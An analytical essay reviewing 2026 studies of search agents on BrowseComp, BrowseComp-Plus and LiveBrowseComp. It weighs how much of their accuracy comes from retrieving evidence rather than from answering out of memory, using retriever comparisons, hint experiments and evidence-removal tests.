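Some utilization gaps might also be correct answers in an unexpected format. Liu and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the reference answers character by character, and found that 19.9% of Kimi's were similar enough to count as formatting problems or near-identical. They think fixing these would improve accuracy with almost no effort. But their measure gives "1934" and "1935" a similarity of 0.75, which falls in the formatting range, even though reformatting can't correct a wrong year. Someone would have to read these answers to know how many were correct.

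### Supplying the gold documents

To see how much improving retrieval could help, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the gold documents directly, without search tools. It answered 87.4% of the questions correctly. With the full evidence set it answered 87.5% correctly, so the documents supporting the other clues made almost no difference.

This test shows that the gold documents contain the answers in a form a model can read. It doesn't show that an agent needs only one gold document, because a model that receives only gold documents has very few candidates to choose from. If the bread paper is the only paper it sees, it can give the title without checking the authors. Kimi's searches returned about 60 different documents per question, and it had to recognize the right one among them.

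GPT-4o's result is also weak evidence of how well each of the six agents reads, because GPT-4o is not one of them. The share of questions missed, 12.5% for GPT-4o, depends on the model and the judge. In the benchmark team's own test, GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents, and annotators confirmed that the documents answered the remaining questions.

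### Comparing agents on the same question

Across the six agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with both the share of evidence documents retrieved in the first 25 searches and the gold recall in the table. Liu and colleagues also tested four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with live web search. A language model judged whether the agent had gathered enough facts, and the correlation with accuracy was again 0.99.

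A correlation over six points, let alone four, is weak evidence that retrieval produces the correct answers. A more capable model may be better at both searching and answering, and the two averages would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

The correlation also depends on what counts as retrieved. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on the same benchmark with a keyword search that fetches up to 1,000 documents per query but initially shows the agent only five. When all fetched documents are counted, gold recall ranged from 86.8% to 95.7% and accuracy from 54.8% to 83.1%, with a correlation of about −0.1 between the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 had slightly higher recall than GPT-5.5 but was 28 points less accurate. Counting only the documents whose excerpts the agent saw raises the correlation to about 0.5.

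Liu and colleagues' better evidence comes from comparing runs on the same question. On 366 of the 830 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. On those questions, agents were right 73.8% of the time when they retrieved one and 2.2% of the time when they didn't.

This comparison links each answer to the retrieval in the same run, which the averages can't do. Both groups also faced the same questions, so the comparison controls for the possibility that easy questions are easier both to search for and to answer.

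This comparison doesn't fully account for differences between the agents, since the stronger ones will more often be in the group that found a gold document. But general ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups. The best and worst agents are 36 points apart in overall accuracy, while the two groups are almost 72 points apart. In a regression that compares agents on the same questions, differences in gold recall account for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b. The rest must come from other differences, such as reading the documents more carefully or checking more of the clues.

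Correct answers without the evidence seem to be rare on the other questions too. In runs that ended with a correct answer, the agents retrieved about 92% of the gold documents on average. A run that retrieved none has a recall of zero, so at most about 8% of correct answers can have come from such runs.

### Finding a document because the answer is already in mind

The models can answer more questions without searching than the 2.2% that Liu and colleagues take as a limit on how often the agents answered from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave three of the models BrowseComp questions with no tools, and counted a question as solved if any of four tries was right. GLM 5.1 solved 23.3%, Kimi K2.6 25.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%. Each model's average accuracy on a single try must be at least a quarter of its four-try rate, or about 6%.

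With search, however, GLM was almost never right without a gold document. It retrieved none on 14.0% of questions, and retrieval gaps account for at least 13.4%, so it can have answered at most about five of the 830 questions correctly without one. When GLM gave an answer it remembered, then, it had nearly always retrieved a gold document too.

A model that suspects the answer can put it in a query, and the search engine will then return documents that contain it. On the bread question, a model that remembers the paper can search for its title and retrieve the gold document. The run counts as successful retrieval followed by a correct answer, even if the model would have given the same answer without searching. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate skill at writing queries from the use of prior knowledge in them.

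The 2.2% is therefore good evidence that these agents rarely answer correctly without retrieving a gold document, but much weaker evidence about how many of their answers depend on one. A closed-book run of each agent on the same 366 questions would show whether the 73.8% also holds for questions the agent can't answer from memory.

### A snippet is not a read document

The six agents opened only one to three documents on a typical question and saw at most the first 512 tokens of the others. According to *BrowseComp-Plus*, the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document contain the answer for 86.5% of the questions. On the other 112 or so questions, an agent can't see the answer in a gold document unless it opens one. If it doesn't open one and answers wrongly, the error counts as a utilization gap, even though the agent never saw the relevant passage.

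Agents do leave useful documents unopened. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, placed a gold page at the top of an agent's first search results, showing its title and a 500-character preview. Their two models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, opened a source with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. The test was small, with 25 or 26 questions per model. Each model had previously got all of its questions wrong from memory, and half of the runs began with that wrong answer already in the conversation. Still, the test shows that an agent may not read a gold page even when it is ranked first.

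An agent that has the passage can still fail for reasons unrelated to understanding it. Pagadala and colleagues also put the decisive passage directly into Nemotron's context at the start of 51 runs. In 19 of them, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. The utilization gap would include such runs along with misreadings, unopened documents and answers that the judge wrongly rejected. Liu and colleagues logged which documents each agent opened, so they could already separate some of these cases.

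### Searching already involves reasoning

The claim that search skill and answer quality are separable holds up fairly well within individual runs. The log records whether the agent retrieved a gold document, and a judge can assess whether the answer was right. On the 366 questions, in about a quarter of the runs where the agent retrieved a gold document, it still failed to answer correctly.

The claim is harder to defend for the underlying abilities. All six agents used the same search engine, so the range in gold recall from 52.0% to 78.7% comes mostly from what they searched for and when they stopped. Some of it comes from a software problem, because 11.3% of Tongyi's search calls had the wrong format and never reached the search engine. Deciding what to search for means interpreting the clues, proposing candidates and noticing when a candidate doesn't fit.

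The answer to one question is the mountain bluebird, Idaho's state bird. The clues include population growth of 2.1% and a border with a region of a neighboring country. Kimi checked the clues against candidate states and arrived at Idaho. GLM took the border clue to mean that the place could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and answered with the Himalayan monal. The two agents made 37 and 38 searches. GLM's searches went wrong because it had misread the question, and a better search engine would not have corrected that.

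Hsu and colleagues saw something similar when they compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7. Both models sometimes searched for a candidate on weak grounds. When the evidence didn't fit, GPT-5.5 tended to drop the candidate and return to the original clues, while Opus often kept researching it. If Opus never retrieves a gold document as a result, the failure counts as a retrieval gap, even though the mistake was in how Opus weighed the evidence.

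The two gaps therefore show how far a run got before it failed, but they don't identify which ability was lacking. One way to isolate the use of evidence would be to give GLM the documents Kimi retrieved on the questions it got wrong and count how many GLM answers correctly. To isolate retrieval, researchers can keep the model fixed and replace the search engine.

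## Experiments that change what is retrieved and watch the answer

Question difficulty affects both retrieval and correctness, so Liu and colleagues compared agents on the same question, but the agents themselves still differed. An experiment can keep both the agent and the questions the same and change only the search tool. Question difficulty and the model's memory then stay constant between runs, so if accuracy rises by more than chance variation, the search tool is the reason. This still doesn't isolate the effect of recall, because an agent that sees different results also writes different queries and stops at a different point.

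### A better retriever

The retriever is the part of a search tool that ranks documents for a query. The *BrowseComp-Plus* team ran ten models on all 830 questions with each of two retrievers. BM25 is a long-established keyword method that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Liu and colleagues also used, matches by meaning. With either one, a search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. Here are six of the models, in percent:

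| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Evidence recall, BM25 | Evidence recall, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 35.5 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
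| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

GPT-5 gained 14.2 points. With 830 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between two accuracies is at most about 5 points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation. All ten models improved, by between 6.5 and 22.4 points, and nine of them also made fewer searches. The team suspects that GPT-5 and o3 saw BrowseComp questions in training, because they answer so many without searching. Such exposure may inflate their scores, but it doesn't explain the gain, since each model's training was the same with both retrievers.

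Qwen3-32B gained little, probably because it made only about one search per question. It answered 83.25% of the questions correctly when *BrowseComp-Plus* gave it all the evidence documents directly.

The results don't show that matching by meaning is better than matching by keywords. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, found that BM25, a keyword method, had done badly largely because its default settings don't penalize long documents enough. With gpt-oss-20b as the agent, changing two settings raised evidence recall from 36.6% to 64.7% and accuracy from 25.9% to 50.6%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning, gave the same agent 57.0% recall and 42.1% accuracy. They chose the new BM25 settings using the benchmark's own questions, which favors BM25. But BM25 did just as well with its default settings when they indexed only the start of each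 document.

Scores with newer retrievers are higher. LightOn (2026) reports 87.59% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with its own small retriever, Reason-ModernColBERT.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*, improved retrieval by giving the retriever more information. An agent usually writes out some reasoning before each search, but an ordinary retriever receives only the query. In one run the query was "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which an ordinary retriever treated as a search for video game studios. The agent's reasoning made clear that it wanted a Grammy-winning musician whose genre was probably progressive house. AgentIR-4B receives the reasoning along with the query. Chen and colleagues built it by training Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 5,238 examples from a different set of questions, and they also tested the reasoning and the training separately:

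| Retriever | Tongyi DeepResearch: accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) | GLM-4.7: accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 48.7 | 59.9 | 50.5 | 66.1 |
| The same, with reasoning added | 55.5 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 65.9 |
| The same, with training only | 59.4 | 70.0 | 57.5 | 75.1 |
| AgentIR-4B (both) | 66.3 | 78.9 | 64.7 | 79.2 |

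The full system raised accuracy over its starting retriever by 17.6 points for Tongyi, 14.2 for GLM-4.7 and 19.4 for gpt-oss-120b. Adding reasoning without training did not improve GLM-4.7's recall, and its accuracy did not change. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested the same untrained version with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and found gains of 4.9 points in recall and 3.3 in accuracy.

Evidence recall doesn't fully determine accuracy, though. Chen and colleagues also tested Agentic-R, a retriever that receives the original question with each query. With Tongyi, its recall was less than a point above BM25's (47.7% against 46.8%), but accuracy was almost 11 points higher. Agentic-R may have found more gold documents and fewer that only confirm a clue. Gold recall for the same runs would show whether it did.

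Some of AgentIR's gain may also depend on the model's memory. In the music example, the agent guessed the genre from memory, and the guess helped the retriever. Vuong and colleagues removed Tongyi's tools and found that it rarely knows the final answer. But it can know enough to search in the right place.

### More results per search

Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results instead of changing the retriever. In their November 2026 study, they examined what a search agent needs to recover from an error already in the conversation. They ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions under 30 conditions, for 3,000 runs per model. A search normally returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open any result and read up to 6,000 characters of it. After 20 rounds, it had to answer without tools.

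Before the first search, the conversation contained no hint, a correct hint or a wrong one. The wrong hint was usually the model's own answer from memory. On a question whose answer is the footballer Sol Campbell, for example, Nemotron had answered David James. In the standard wording, the assistant says the hint is its best guess but that it isn't sure.

| Model | Hint | Accuracy (%) | Gave the wrong hint as its answer (%) | Gold recall (%) | Opened a gold page (%) | Searches |
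|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 29 | 2 | 50.4 | 31 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 26 | 10 | 51.4 | 29 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Correct | 46 | 2 | 57.9 | 38 | 13.3 |
| Nemotron | None | 13 | 3 | 24.6 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 19 | 21 | 31.4 | 14 | 8.7 |
| Nemotron | Correct | 34 | 1 | 35.2 | 12 | 8.5 |

(In the rows without a wrong hint, the fourth column shows how often the model gave that same wrong answer anyway.)

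Small differences in this table mean little, because accuracy fell by 4 points and gold recall by 5.4 when Pagadala and colleagues reran Qwen3.5 with nothing changed. The wrong hint had a clearer effect, making the two models on average 13.0 points more likely to give the answer it suggested (95% interval 8.5 to 17.5).

The correct hint raised accuracy and also gold recall, which rose by 10.6 points for Nemotron. This is some experimental support for the idea that an agent finds a document because it already has the answer in mind, which Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out. Accuracy rose by 17 and 21 points, but the share of runs that opened a gold page rose by only 7 and 3, so many of the extra correct answers came from runs that didn't open a gold page.

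They then raised the number of results per search from five to 20 while keeping the wrong hint. Averaged over both models on the same 100 questions, the changes in percentage points were:

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gold recall | +8.6 | 3.4 to 14.0 |
| Runs that opened a gold page | −1.0 | −7.0 to 5.0 |
| Accuracy | +0.5 | −5.0 to 6.0 |

The agents' searches returned about 49 more distinct pages per question, including more gold pages, but the agents did not open gold pages more often or answer better.

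The accuracy interval includes a modest benefit. Switching GPT-5 to a better retriever raised accuracy by about 0.8 points for each added point of evidence recall. At that rate, 8.6 points of recall would add about 7 points of accuracy, slightly above the interval's upper end. The comparison is rough because one study counts evidence documents and the other counts gold documents. Still, it suggests that the extra results raised accuracy less per point of recall than GPT-5's better retriever did, though the effect could have been half as large.

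In other experiments, retrieving more results sometimes helps. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), going from four to eight web results per search raised one agent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 43.8% to 47.0%, and further increases up to 20 results brought smaller gains. *MemSearch-o1* (2026) found that as the number of results grew, accuracy kept rising on MuSiQue but eventually fell on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The system in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) saves results as files for the agent to search through. Saving up to 10,000 documents per query instead of 100 brought no clear gain.

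### Retrieval, delivery and completion

The smaller experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, with 25 or 26 questions per model, shows where runs fail. They distinguish three stages: the search has to return the source (retrieval), the relevant text has to reach the model (delivery), and the model has to stop searching and answer (completion). Placing a gold page first in the results guarantees retrieval, and putting the decisive passage into the model's context guarantees delivery. The accuracy gains, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

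| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page ranked first, against ordinary search | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Decisive passage in context, against ordinary search | +57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) | +26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) |
| Decisive passage in context, against an uninformative passage | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) |

Giving the agents the passage helped more than twice as much as ranking its page first, which is consistent with how often they left that page unopened. The intervals are wide because there were few questions.

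Nemotron gained less from receiving the decisive passage mostly because it often failed to give a usable answer. It gave one in only 26 of the 51 runs with the passage, but 21 of those answers were correct. The strict scoring rule also rejected four correct answers because they were in bold. With the same passages and questions but no search tool, Nemotron was right in 93 of 104 runs. It could evidently read the passages, but often kept searching when it had the tool.

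Much stronger models can also retrieve evidence well but score low because they don't finish. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with a limit of 100 rounds. Its evidence recall was 74.7%, but its accuracy was only 45.1% because it reached the limit on 354 of the 830 questions and those counted as wrong. These figures imply that it was right on about 79% of the questions it finished.

### Why a better retriever can help when more results don't

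Both changes raise recall, but they add documents at different ranks. A better retriever moves gold documents into the top five. In the *BrowseComp-Plus* experiment, each of those five came with roughly 400 words of text, which often included the answer, so the agent could use a document without opening it. The extra results in the hint study ranked 6 to 20 and came with previews of about 80 words each, so an agent would usually have had to open one to use it.

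Re-ranking is a useful comparison because it improves the order of the results without giving the agent more of them. Meng and colleagues used a small model to reorder BM25's top 50 passages before showing the agent the best five. For gpt-oss-20b, evidence recall rose from 61.6% to 71.6% and accuracy from 57.2% to 68.9%. Recall rose by about as much in the hint study, which measured it on gold documents rather than evidence, but this time accuracy rose too.

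They also gave two agents a tool for reading full documents and tested it with five retrievers. In all ten combinations, recall fell and accuracy rose. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for instance, GLM-4.7-Flash's recall fell from 58.0% to 48.2% and its accuracy rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The agents searched less and read more of what they had found.

Longer result lists also use more context. Twenty results of 512 tokens each add about 10,000 tokens per search, which would fill gpt-oss-20b's context window after 12 searches. With five results per search, that would take about 50 searches. Shorter results leave more room. When Meng and colleagues replaced the 512-token excerpts with passages of at most 250 words, using the SPLADE-v3 retriever, the share of runs that gpt-oss-20b finished rose from 82.4% to 98.0%. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.6%, even though recall fell by about 8 points. Context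 length probably mattered less in the hint study, because 20 of its short previews are about as long as five 512-token excerpts.

The agents in the hint study also began with a wrong answer in the conversation, and some models hold on to such an answer even when they have the evidence. Pagadala and colleagues tested this without search tools, giving each model the same passages containing the answer, with and without a wrong claim. On 523 questions, Nemotron's accuracy was 73.2% without the claim, 57.2% when an earlier assistant message stated it confidently, and 40.3% when the user insisted on it. Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss stayed within about two points of their usual accuracy after the confident message. Holding on to an early answer could therefore have limited Nemotron's gain from extra results, but this explanation is less convincing for Qwen3.5.

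The two agents that committed to the wrong hint also differed in what they retrieved. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended with the hinted answer, eight had retrieved the gold page and three had opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that ended with that answer had retrieved the page. More search results might help Nemotron find it, but Qwen3.5 had already retrieved it in most of these runs.

The choice of agent may matter as much as the kind of change. Nemotron scored 16% with both BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, even though its gold recall was 9 points higher with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With only 100 questions, a gain of several points could go undetected, but the results show no sign of the jump that *BrowseComp-Plus* reports for most of its models. Separating these explanations would require running one agent with five and 20 results, with short and long previews, and with and without the wrong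 hint.

### Taking the evidence away

Another kind of experiment removes the evidence for questions the agent got right. *Learning to Search* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with DBAgent, which answers questions about pictures. For example, DBAgent might be shown a landmark and asked about its history without being told its name. It can answer directly, search by image or search Wikipedia text. Retrieval counts as correct if the right Wikipedia article appears in the results at any point.

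DBAgent answered 70.4% of questions correctly after correct retrieval and 11.4% after incorrect retrieval. Well-known landmarks may be easier both to look up and to remember, so the 59-point difference could partly reflect differences in question difficulty.

To check, they took only the cases where both retrieval and the answer had been correct, removed the retrieved evidence, and gave the underlying model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, just the picture and the question. It still answered 32.8% correctly on the E-VQA dataset and 35.1% on the InfoSeek dataset, down from 100% with the evidence. The paper doesn't report case counts or confidence intervals for these figures.

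Most of the successes probably depended on the evidence, but the fall in accuracy somewhat overstates how many. Accuracy started at 100% only because correct answers were selected, and some of those would have been wrong on a second try even with the evidence. If the test used the underlying model as it was before DBAgent's training, losing that training also contributed to the fall. As with any closed-book test, the third that remained correct doesn't measure how many answers ignored the evidence.

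The results also support the concern about question difficulty, because the model could already answer more of the questions on which DBAgent succeeded. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered 32.8% of these questions on E-VQA and 35.1% on InfoSeek, compared with 20.3% and 23.7% of all questions in the two datasets.

The test also leaves out the questions that DBAgent got wrong after correct retrieval. If the article had misled the model on some of these, removing it would have corrected those answers and reduced the net benefit of retrieval. Measuring that benefit would require running DBAgent on every question with and without the right article in the collection. LiveBrowseComp reports a similar test on text search agents, which removed all supporting documents from the index.

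## LiveBrowseComp: answering without search, and searching without the evidence

The DBAgent test removed both the search tool and the evidence. The *LiveBrowseComp* test, from May 2026, removed the evidence but kept the search tool, yet all six models solved fewer questions than they had without the tool.

The team ran this test and two others before building a new benchmark. The team concludes that search agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, a pattern it calls Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence. The tests are good evidence that memory guides many searches, but much weaker evidence that the answers don't depend on what the searches return. The test with the missing documents suggests that the answers do depend on the search results.

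### What models can answer without searching

The team gave six models a closed-book test on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH (its Chinese counterpart), GAIA (general assistant tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). Each model had four tries at each question, and the team counted a question as solved if any try was right. The models solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions on each benchmark, averaging 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score on BrowseComp, 44.5%.

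Models with similar scores when using search can differ widely in how much they can answer from memory. Search tools raised MiniMax's BrowseComp score by 28.5 points, to 73.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%.

These closed-book scores are far above the 4.58% that Vuong and colleagues found for Tongyi DeepResearch, partly because a question counts as correct if the model answers it correctly in any of four tries. MiniMax's average accuracy on a single try could be as low as 11.1%. The instructions also told each model to make its "best educated guess" when uncertain.

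*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of very hard search questions in 13 languages. The team tested 500 candidate questions on seven models without internet access, and had to allow for lucky guesses. At least one model answered 121 of the questions correctly. The team removed the 54 that two or more models got right, along with 23 that only one model got right but whose answers, such as an exact figure, were too specific to guess. It kept the other 44 because a model might have guessed the answer, such as the name of an Indonesian city.

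The same distinction would help in interpreting LiveBrowseComp's closed-book scores. A correct full title for the bread paper almost certainly comes from memory, while a correct state bird may be a guess from a short list.

Some models may also have trained on BrowseComp questions or similar ones. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% with 230 billion parameters, the fewest of the open models in the study, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4% with 1.6 trillion. Larger models usually remember more facts, so size doesn't explain the difference. Part of it could be that DeepSeek was tested with its reasoning mode off. LiveBrowseComp points out that broad knowledge can cover a benchmark's questions without any contamination, but it doesn't test whether that happened here.

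New questions about old facts, as hard as BrowseComp's, would help separate the two explanations. HyperBrowseComp's candidate questions roughly fit this description. The seven models together solved only 24% of them, so no single model solved more than that. But Aji and colleagues set out to write harder questions than BrowseComp's, so the low scores are only weak evidence that training on similar material raises BrowseComp scores.

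### Searching an index without the evidence

To see what happens when search can't confirm a guess, the team took the fixed document collection from BrowseComp-Plus and removed all the gold and evidence documents from the search index. The agents could still search as usual, but the index held only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer.

Here are the results, in percent. The middle column is a minimum, calculated by dividing the closed-book score by four:

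| Model | No tools: right in any of four tries | No tools: average accuracy, at least | Evidence removed: right in any of four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

LiveBrowseComp argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches found nothing useful. It interprets the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% as a sign that agents use search to confirm their own guesses, and do badly when they can't.

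But the fall is also evidence that agents don't simply answer from memory regardless of what they retrieve. An agent that answered only from memory would have scored about the same with the evidence removed as with no tools. Removing the evidence changed many answers, so those answers were grounded in it.

Dropping an unconfirmed guess can also be sensible. Suppose an agent is 50% sure that the answer to the bread question is a paper it remembers. If the guess is right, a search for the title would normally find the paper nine times out of ten, and if it's wrong, no search will support it. The agent can't detect that someone removed the paper from the index, so when the search finds nothing, its confidence in the guess should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%.

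Whether the low scores are a fault depends on what the agents did after dropping their guesses. An agent that reported finding no answer acted reasonably, while one that picked a wrong answer from a hard negative was misled. The table counts both as wrong, and the paper doesn't say how often each happened.

Some of the fall may have come from instructions that made agents less willing to answer when they could search. The closed-book prompt asked for a guess, but the search prompt that most of the models used told them to avoid "unsupported speculation" and to answer once they had enough information.

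The one-in-four scoring also makes the size of the fall uncertain. Without tools, an agent can make four different guesses, and only one has to be right. If searching led it to the same wrong document every time, its score would fall even if its average accuracy hardly changed. This remains possible for the two GLM models and DeepSeek, because their scores with the evidence removed are above the lowest average they could have had without tools. For MiniMax and the two Kimi models, average accuracy must have fallen. The study also calculated averages over the four tries, and publishing them for both conditions would show how much average accuracy changed for each of the six models.

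It's also unclear how much of the fall comes from the leftover documents. The hard negatives were included because they look relevant, so they may well suggest wrong candidates. A follow-up experiment could test this by keeping the prompt the same and comparing search tools that return nothing, irrelevant documents, or hard negatives. Recording each model's guess before its first search would also show whether the agent dropped a correct answer or never produced it in that run.

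### Where the queries come from

The team also traced each search query on BrowseComp-Plus to the place where its key information first appeared. A query counted as model-originated if that place was the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it was a search result. On the bread question, a search for a professor whose name the agent had just read on a staff page would be retrieval-originated. A search for "The Fundamentals of Bread Making" before any result had mentioned it would be model-originated.

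More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% later in the runs. This is good evidence that agents bring a lot of their own knowledge to a search, but it doesn't show that they were confirming an answer, because a model can also search for its own ideas to test them.

Kimi K2.6's search for the mountain bluebird, which Liu and colleagues describe, is an example of this. If the states Kimi checked came from its own reasoning, the queries would count as model-originated, even though it was ruling candidates out.

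Searching from guesses can also fail. On another question, the clues led through an interview with the author of a 2020 article. Kimi guessed at the game and life skill involved, such as "Animal Crossing" and "patience", and used up its budget after 90 searches without finding the author. GLM 5.1 identified the interviewer, then the author, and answered correctly after 37 searches.

The share of model-originated queries may rise because search results stop providing new leads, so agents have to come up with their own. Liu and colleagues found that on the same benchmark, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, added no new evidence. The first five searches turned up about half of the evidence that agents had after 25.

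*LiveBrowseComp* adds that agents often merely rephrase a query after it fails, but gives no figure. Liu and colleagues measured the word overlap between consecutive queries and found that near-repeats made up at most 1.5% of query changes for five of their six agents. Their measure would miss a query rephrased in different words, so the claim in *LiveBrowseComp* could still be right.

LiveBrowseComp also measured how often agents used the evidence they retrieved. When a search returned evidence supporting the answer, it counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1.

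These low rates are compatible with the six-agent study, in which agents that retrieved a gold document were right 73.8% of the time, because the evidence-use rate is a share of retrievals and accuracy is a share of questions. For example, if an agent's searches return the bread paper six times and the agent discusses it after only two of them, its evidence-use rate is one third even if it then answers correctly.

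Liu and colleagues found that 20% to 29% of searches returned only evidence that the agent already had. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't explain whether these searches count against the evidence-use rate. It also doesn't say whether people or software did the coding for either measure, or how reliable the coding was.

### How a remembered answer becomes a retrieved document

The three models in both studies, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can answer some questions from memory. Yet Liu and colleagues found that agents that missed the gold documents were right only 2.2% of the time. Scoring explains some of the difference, since the 2.2% is for single tries. Most of the rest is probably because an agent that guesses the right answer can search for it and retrieve the gold document.

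Suppose an agent reliably remembers the answers to 10 of 100 questions and, when allowed to search, also finds the evidence for all ten. Its closed-book accuracy is 10%, but when it searches, it is never right without the evidence. When the agent misses the gold documents, it usually had no good guess to search for.

With the documents removed from the index, an agent can't retrieve them even if it guesses the right answer. The three shared models then solved 9.4%, 2.3% and 7.0% of the questions in at least one of four tries, so their combined average on a single try must be between about 1.6% and 6.2%. The 2.2% falls within that range. The studies used different questions and runs, so this is only a rough comparison, but their results don't conflict. Both suggest that these agents seldom answer correctly when they can't find a supporting document.

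So memory can raise retrieval scores as well as accuracy. In the table of four outcomes, a question whose answer the agent remembers usually ends up as found and right (*b*) rather than right without the evidence (*r*). If the agent would otherwise have missed the evidence and answered wrongly, *h* and *a* both rise and the gap between them stays the same. Someone looking only at the averages would think the agent searches well and uses what it finds.

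The correct hints that Pagadala and colleagues gave their agents had this effect on gold recall. It is harder to say how often this happens without a hint. The LiveBrowseComp team could find out by coding whether the *answer* appeared in a query before it appeared in any search result, instead of coding where the query's key information came from. Among the runs that retrieved a gold document and answered correctly, this would show how many started from the right guess.

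### A benchmark of recent facts

The LiveBrowseComp benchmark is designed to prevent models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 human-written questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the team built the benchmark. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The team left out widely reported events because models might learn about them soon after they happen.

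One example in the paper is to find the title of an art film about diaspora. Two companies made the film, one named after a 1970s planning method in which every budget starts from zero, and one artist directed it and played the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film from March 2026. Reviewers checked each question's evidence and tried to find older pages that could replace the recent ones. Three other people then tried to answer each question, and the team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

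Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the scores were as follows, in percent, averaged over four tries:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | −28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | −35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | −27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | −27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | −23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | −13.8 |
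| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | −34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | −30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | −30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | −30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | −32.4 |

(The paper describes the falls as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores give 13.8 to 35.8.)

These results are strong evidence that agents can do more than confirm what they already know. GPT-5.4 answered fewer than 2% of the questions from memory and 43.2% with search, so more than 41 percentage points depended on having the tools. The agents could still use memory for some steps, because only one clue has to be recent. For example, one question starts with a vulnerability disclosed in 2026, but its answer is 2020, the year of an older vulnerability.

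The team attributes the lower scores to models being less able to answer from memory, not to harder questions. To support this, it had a separate group of people try questions from both benchmarks, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports the same conclusion without qualification.

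The human results make it less likely that the new questions are simply harder. But they don't show that the new questions are as hard for agents as the old ones, since agents' tools may read some sites less well than a person with a browser. Agents may also have found published answers to BrowseComp questions online, which would raise their scores on the older benchmark.

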